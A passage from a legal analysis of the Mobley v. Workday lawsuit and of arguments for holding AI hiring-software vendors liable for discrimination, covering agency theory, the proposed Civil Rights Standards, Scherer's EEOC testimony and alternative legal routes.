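The same ruling revived a disability claim by Hughes, who alleges discrimination because of asthma and having survived cancer. According to HR Dive, Lin thought the new complaint had strengthened the claim by connecting the rejections to screening based on medical leave and on patterns of treatment and recovery. Software could disadvantage someone this way without seeing a diagnosis, since a gap in a work history might be enough. Lin threw out two other additions because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to make them: Rowe's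 claim of discrimination as an Asian American, and a theory that Workday is liable as an ordinary employer because it used the same hiring procedures on its own staff.

### Workday's answer and the evidence

As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Law360 reported in June that a judge had refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, ruling that attorney-client privilege protects it. The plaintiffs will have to argue their case without that potentially useful evidence.

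On September 14 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Unlike the age collective, these classes could include people who never opted in. Certification also requires the court to find that the plaintiffs' lawyers can represent the classes adequately, and in January Lin said the evidence indicated that these lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective as well.

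Workday mainly answers that its customers control hiring. Customers decide whether to use the features and how to configure them, and their recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. Workday calls itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge", and argues that a court could judge whether it was an agent only by looking at each job separately. This could be a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because a recruiter who ignores the scores has delegated very little to Workday. But a recruiter who opens only the applications rated "strong" has delegated a good deal, even if that recruiter makes every final decision.

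Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI assessed the great majority of the 15,000 people in the collective. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. Lin suggested in 2025 that the parties could use graduation years in place of age to work out whom to notify, but these may or may not be accurate enough to prove a disparity.

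In 2024, Lin let Mobley's claim proceed partly because Workday was the common denominator in his rejections. Bot Mutiny reports an argument from Workday that bears directly on this reasoning. Workday says the plaintiffs' own declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the challenged features and from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, fewer than one in five of these employers used the features, and the features cannot explain most of the failed applications.

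However, the comparison does not show that the features are harmless. Most applications fail at any employer, so bias in a tool might show up only as a difference between the rates at which older and younger applicants advance, and nobody can calculate that difference without knowing or estimating their ages. Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

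## Scherer's case for vendor liability and the objections to it

Scherer does not appear to have commented publicly on any of these rulings, but he was following the lawsuit before the first one. On October 13, 2023, three months before Lin dismissed Mobley's original complaint, he spoke to employment lawyers at an Oregon State Bar conference. His session materials reprinted the complaint and Workday's motion to dismiss it. He did not discuss the case in his slides, but he advised employers to investigate automated hiring tools before acquiring them, because vendors are "massively overhyping tools' capabilities and underplaying their legal risks".

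That is a warning about what employers risk. The materials also included an EEOC press release about iTutorGroup, an employer that agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a hiring discrimination suit. The previous winter, Scherer had described what vendors themselves should owe applicants, both in proposed rules and at an EEOC hearing.

### The Civil Rights Standards

The proposed rules are the *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (2022), which the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) wrote with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and four other organizations. The document credits organizations rather than people, so it is unclear which provisions Scherer drafted, but he was closely involved. The document lists him first of its two contacts, and a month later he explained to the EEOC what "we tried to do" with it.

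The Standards would classify vendors as employment agencies. Their definition covers businesses that procure workers, as Title VII's does, and adds anyone who knowingly sells software "used to make or inform employment decisions". The stated reason is that vendors increasingly fill roles that employment agencies used to fill.

An independent auditor would have to examine each tool before its first use and at least once a year afterward, separately for every position it screens for. The employer and the vendor would both be responsible for having the audits done. They could agree on which of them pays, but neither could contract out of the duty. Both selling and using a discriminatory tool would be unlawful, and the Standards would ban tools that analyze personality, facial movements or tone of voice.

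If a tool did discriminate, everyone who used, sold, distributed or developed it would be jointly and severally liable, so a rejected applicant could collect the whole award from the vendor if the employer had gone bankrupt. The Standards justify this rule partly by cases like that one, and partly by cases in which a jury cannot determine each party's share of the fault.

The Standards reverse the position on less discriminatory alternatives that Scherer and two employer-side lawyers took in their 2019 South Carolina article. The article proposed that the applicant should have to prove that the employer had considered and rejected a better option, whereas the Standards would require the employer or vendor to prove that no valid method was less discriminatory. Scherer wrote both with co-authors, so it is hard to say how far his own view changed.

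### Scherer at the EEOC

Scherer presented the Standards to the EEOC on January 31, 2023. His written testimony, *Confronting the Threat of Employment Discrimination in the Algorithmic Age* (2023), traced much of the risk of discrimination to how vendors design their products. Some prominent vendors claim to rate candidates on qualities such as "empathy" and "influence". In his view, no generic personality score could be job related for the position in question, as Title VII requires. He had made the same complaint in 2022 about HireVue, whose assessments he described as "not moored" to what specific jobs involve.

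He also objected to tools that rely on correlation alone. He quoted an example from the South Carolina article, in which a company trains a tool on its best engineers, who are mostly white men. The tool learns whatever these men have in common, including traits that have nothing to do with engineering. It then scores women and nonwhite applicants less accurately. The women and nonwhite applicants it does recommend may be those who most resemble the current staff rather than the most capable, so they may also be less likely to stay in the job. An employer that buys a finished model is unlikely to notice either problem.

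This supports making vendors liable, but Scherer did not tell the commissioners that Title VII already does so. When he described existing law, he discussed only employers' duties. He asked the EEOC for guidance on correlation and on testing tools for disability discrimination. The ACLU (2023), not Scherer, asked for guidance on when vendors can be directly liable, in its comments on the agency's draft enforcement plan.

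A commissioner at the hearing asked Scherer about small businesses. According to CDIA's *Unofficial Transcript Annotated* (2023), a machine-made transcript, he replied that the Standards try to put the cost of compliance on whichever party is best placed to bear it. If a vendor sells a discriminatory tool to an employer with fewer than 15 full-time workers, the vendor alone would pay. He expected this to give the vendor a strong reason to make sure the customer used the tool as intended and did not modify it.

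The exception would matter mainly under state law. Title VII does not cover employers with fewer than 15 employees, whereas California's FEHA generally covers those with five or more. The agent theory does not help applicants to employers below Title VII's threshold either, because Title VII applies to an agent only if the employer itself is covered.

### Two arguments that are easy to confuse

The employment-agency argument in the Standards runs as follows.

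1. Vendors now do much of the work that employment agencies used to do.
2. Whoever does that work should have an employment agency's duties.
3. The law should therefore define vendors as employment agencies.

The conclusion is about what the law should be. Lin's order of July 2024 rejected a different claim, that Workday is already an employment agency under the present definition. Her ruling is therefore not evidence against the Standards. If anything, it gives their supporters a reason to want a new definition. The Standards do not rely on the word "procure" to cover software, which suggests that their drafters saw the difficulty too.

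The agent argument, which Lin accepted as plausible on the facts Mobley alleged, is about the law as it stands.

1. Title VII counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer.
2. A company is an agent if an employer has delegated one of its traditional functions to it.
3. Employers have delegated the screening of applicants to Workday.
4. Applicants can therefore sue Workday as an employer.

Scherer does not make the agent argument in his testimony or his Oregon slides. The Standards define an employer to include "an agent of such a person", much as Title VII does, but they do not explain whether a vendor would be such an agent. Scherer plainly supports vendor liability, but the agent theory should be credited to Mobley's lawyers, the EEOC and Lin.

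### Objections to the agent theory

Vendors can object that they are independent contractors. They run their own businesses, choose their own methods and sell to many customers, so they do not look like part of any employer. But in agency law an independent contractor can also be an agent, as a lawyer in private practice is when negotiating for a client. Whether someone is a contractor or an employee mostly decides whether the person who hired them must pay for their wrongs, not whether they are an agent.

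Loyalty is more of a problem. At common law, an agent must put the principal's interests first when acting on the principal's behalf. A vendor that uses one model to rank the same nurse for two competing hospitals does not obviously owe either hospital that loyalty. But a real estate broker also serves several clients at once, so serving both hospitals does not by itself rule out an agency relationship. Lin avoided the loyalty question by considering only what the employer had delegated. An appeals court might instead start from the common law, as the Supreme Court did when it interpreted the undefined word "employee" in Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden (1992).

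Control raises a similar difficulty, because an employer that cannot inspect a model can hardly control how it scores people. But clients are principals even though they seldom understand everything their lawyers do, because they can say what they want done and end the relationship. An employer can likewise choose which jobs to use a tool for, set a cut-off score, switch the tool off and cancel the contract.

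In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson says that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". If so, the employers have delegated little to Workday. But this defense also helps the plaintiffs, because the more control employers have, the harder it is for Workday to argue that it is too independent to be their agent. The agent theory fits best when control is shared, with the employer deciding what the tool is for and the vendor deciding how it scores people.

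Vendors also lack some of the information needed to audit a hiring tool. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, reports that the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. The data belongs to the employers, who keep it in separate password-protected accounts that Workday is not free to open. A vendor may therefore know how its model works without knowing whom each customer rejected. The customer has those records but doesn't know why the model gave the rejected applicants low scores. Since testing for disparate impact requires the hiring outcomes and fixing the tool requires access to the model, this is a good practical argument for the shared duty to audit in the Standards, and perhaps a better one than the argument about bankruptcy.

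A third objection is that only the employer should be liable for what its agent does. Respondeat superior does make the employer liable for the agent's wrongs, but the agent remains liable too. If a delivery driver negligently hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue both the driver and the company.

The driver comparison is limited, however, because everyone has a duty not to injure pedestrians, whereas Title VII imposes duties only on the kinds of defendant it lists. Suing an agent is normal under the common law, but that does not establish that Congress allowed it in Title VII. To establish that, the plaintiffs need the broad reading of "any agent", which no appeals court has yet ruled on in this case.

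Liability might also burden the software industry. Lin's version of the agent theory is fairly modest because it excludes spreadsheets and other programs that merely apply the employer's criteria. The Standards are much broader. A company that contracts with an employer just to store candidates' information would count as an employment agency, although it would be liable for discrimination only if it was also involved in a tool that scores or ranks people.

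The audits could be expensive. A vendor with 1,000 customers, each using its tool for 20 different positions, would share responsibility for 20,000 position-specific analyses a year, and a single audit report might not cover many of them because employers define their jobs differently. Damages would add to the expense. The Standards would give each member of a successful class at least $500 for each unlawful practice, so a class of 15,000 people would be owed at least $7.5 million per practice.

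In CDIA's transcript, Scherer accepts that audits would slow innovation somewhat, but argues that this is worth it when the alternative is leaving discriminatory tools on the market. Another witness, a computer scientist, gave a reason to think that a tool can be made less discriminatory without becoming much less accurate. In the witness's illustration, one model is 90 percent accurate and selects groups at very different rates, while another is 89.5 percent accurate with much smaller disparities. A developer that searches only for accuracy will pick the first. The witness said that, in practice, developers do find considerable room to reduce disparities. Usually only the developer can choose between such models, which is a strong reason to make it liable for the choice.

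Whether liability changes that choice depends partly on contracts. Lin has so far only let the agency theory proceed, so the National Law Review goes too far in saying that "Courts treat AI vendors as agents," but it also says that "contracts treat customers as guarantors." If the employer has promised to reimburse the vendor, a judgment may cost the vendor very little. Joint and several liability would still protect the applicant, but it would give the vendor less reason to build a better tool.

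### Recommendations that recruiters rarely override

The agent theory is easiest to apply when nobody at the employer has looked at the application. According to Chang, Mobley's rejections often came within minutes, and often before anyone had opened his file. If the plaintiffs can prove this, and that Workday's model made the decision, it will be hard to deny that the employer delegated it.

Tools that only recommend applicants are a harder case. Suppose a tool rates 200 of 1,000 applicants "strong", and a recruiter opens 190 of those applications and only 10 of the other 800. An applicant rated "strong" has a 95 percent chance of having the application read, compared with 1.25 percent for everyone else. The vendor is therefore doing nearly all of the initial screening.

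A low rate of disagreement does not prove that the recruiter defers to the tool if the recruiter reads every file. The recruiter may agree because the tool is right, or because it checks for a license that the employer requires. Courts would need records of which files recruiters opened, and when, to tell agreement from deference. Employers may have those records, but Mobley has not sued any employers.

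The answer also depends on which law applies. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to test some hiring tools for bias, but Scherer complained in Oregon that it covers only tools that effectively replace human decision-making. A recruiter opening ten low-rated files might be enough to exempt a tool. The recruiter's habits would hardly matter under the Standards, which cover any score that helps to inform a decision. The agent theory falls somewhere between the two, and Lin has not said how much deference to a tool counts as delegation.

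Scherer would also let applicants ask for a human review. A commissioner asked him how this could work without losing the efficiency that employers want from AI, and he answered, "sadly I don't think it can". He suggested giving the reviewer the tool's recommendation and the factors behind it, so that the reviewer would not have to start from scratch. He also suggested letting the applicant explain what the tool had missed. A reviewer who sees the recommendation first may simply adopt it. The applicant's explanation is probably more valuable, since it gives the reviewer information the tool did not have.

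### Other routes to the vendor

California has written something close to the agent theory into its regulations. In October 2023 Scherer wrote that the state's draft rules on automated hiring tools were apparently "in limbo". The California Civil Rights Council later adopted a revised version, which took effect on October 1, 2025. The regulations define an agent as anyone who acts on an employer's behalf, directly or indirectly, to perform a function employers traditionally perform, expressly including screening applicants with an automated system. Such an agent also counts as an employer under FEHA. A vendor can still dispute that it acts on the employer's behalf, but it can no longer argue that software is different from other ways of screening people.

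In Kistler v. Eightfold, filed in January 2026, job applicants argue that the vendor's scores are consumer reports, like the background checks that employers buy from credit bureaus. This claim does not require them to prove that Eightfold discriminated or acted as an employer's agent. The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply such reports to others. An employer must get an applicant's permission before obtaining a report and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The applicant can dispute errors with the company that supplied the report.

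The National Law Review points out that this approach spares plaintiffs from having to prove bias. It also makes the employer's control irrelevant, because it depends on the vendor's own business. But it is at best a partial substitute for a discrimination claim, because a vendor could obtain every permission, disclose every score and correct every factual error, and its model could still give older applicants lower scores. The applicants would at least know the scores existed, which might help them bring a discrimination claim later.

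Congress could settle the matter by amending Title VII, either to adopt the Standards' definition of an employment agency or to extend to vendors the rule that forbids unions from causing an employer to discriminate. The second option would be narrower, because the applicant would have to show that the vendor's product caused the employer's discrimination.

Either would need careful drafting. The No Robot Bosses Act, a 2023 Senate bill that Scherer included in his Oregon materials, would have required employers to test their tools and let applicants appeal, but Congress did not pass it. The bill defined a covered employer to include anyone acting in an employer's interest "in relation to any individual performing work for remuneration". That wording fits a vendor that monitors employees but may not fit one that screens applicants, because applicants are not yet working for the employer.

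Even a well-drafted amendment would probably come too late for Mobley. In Landgraf v. USI Film Products (1994), a case about an earlier amendment to Title VII, the Supreme Court held that new liability does not apply to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so.
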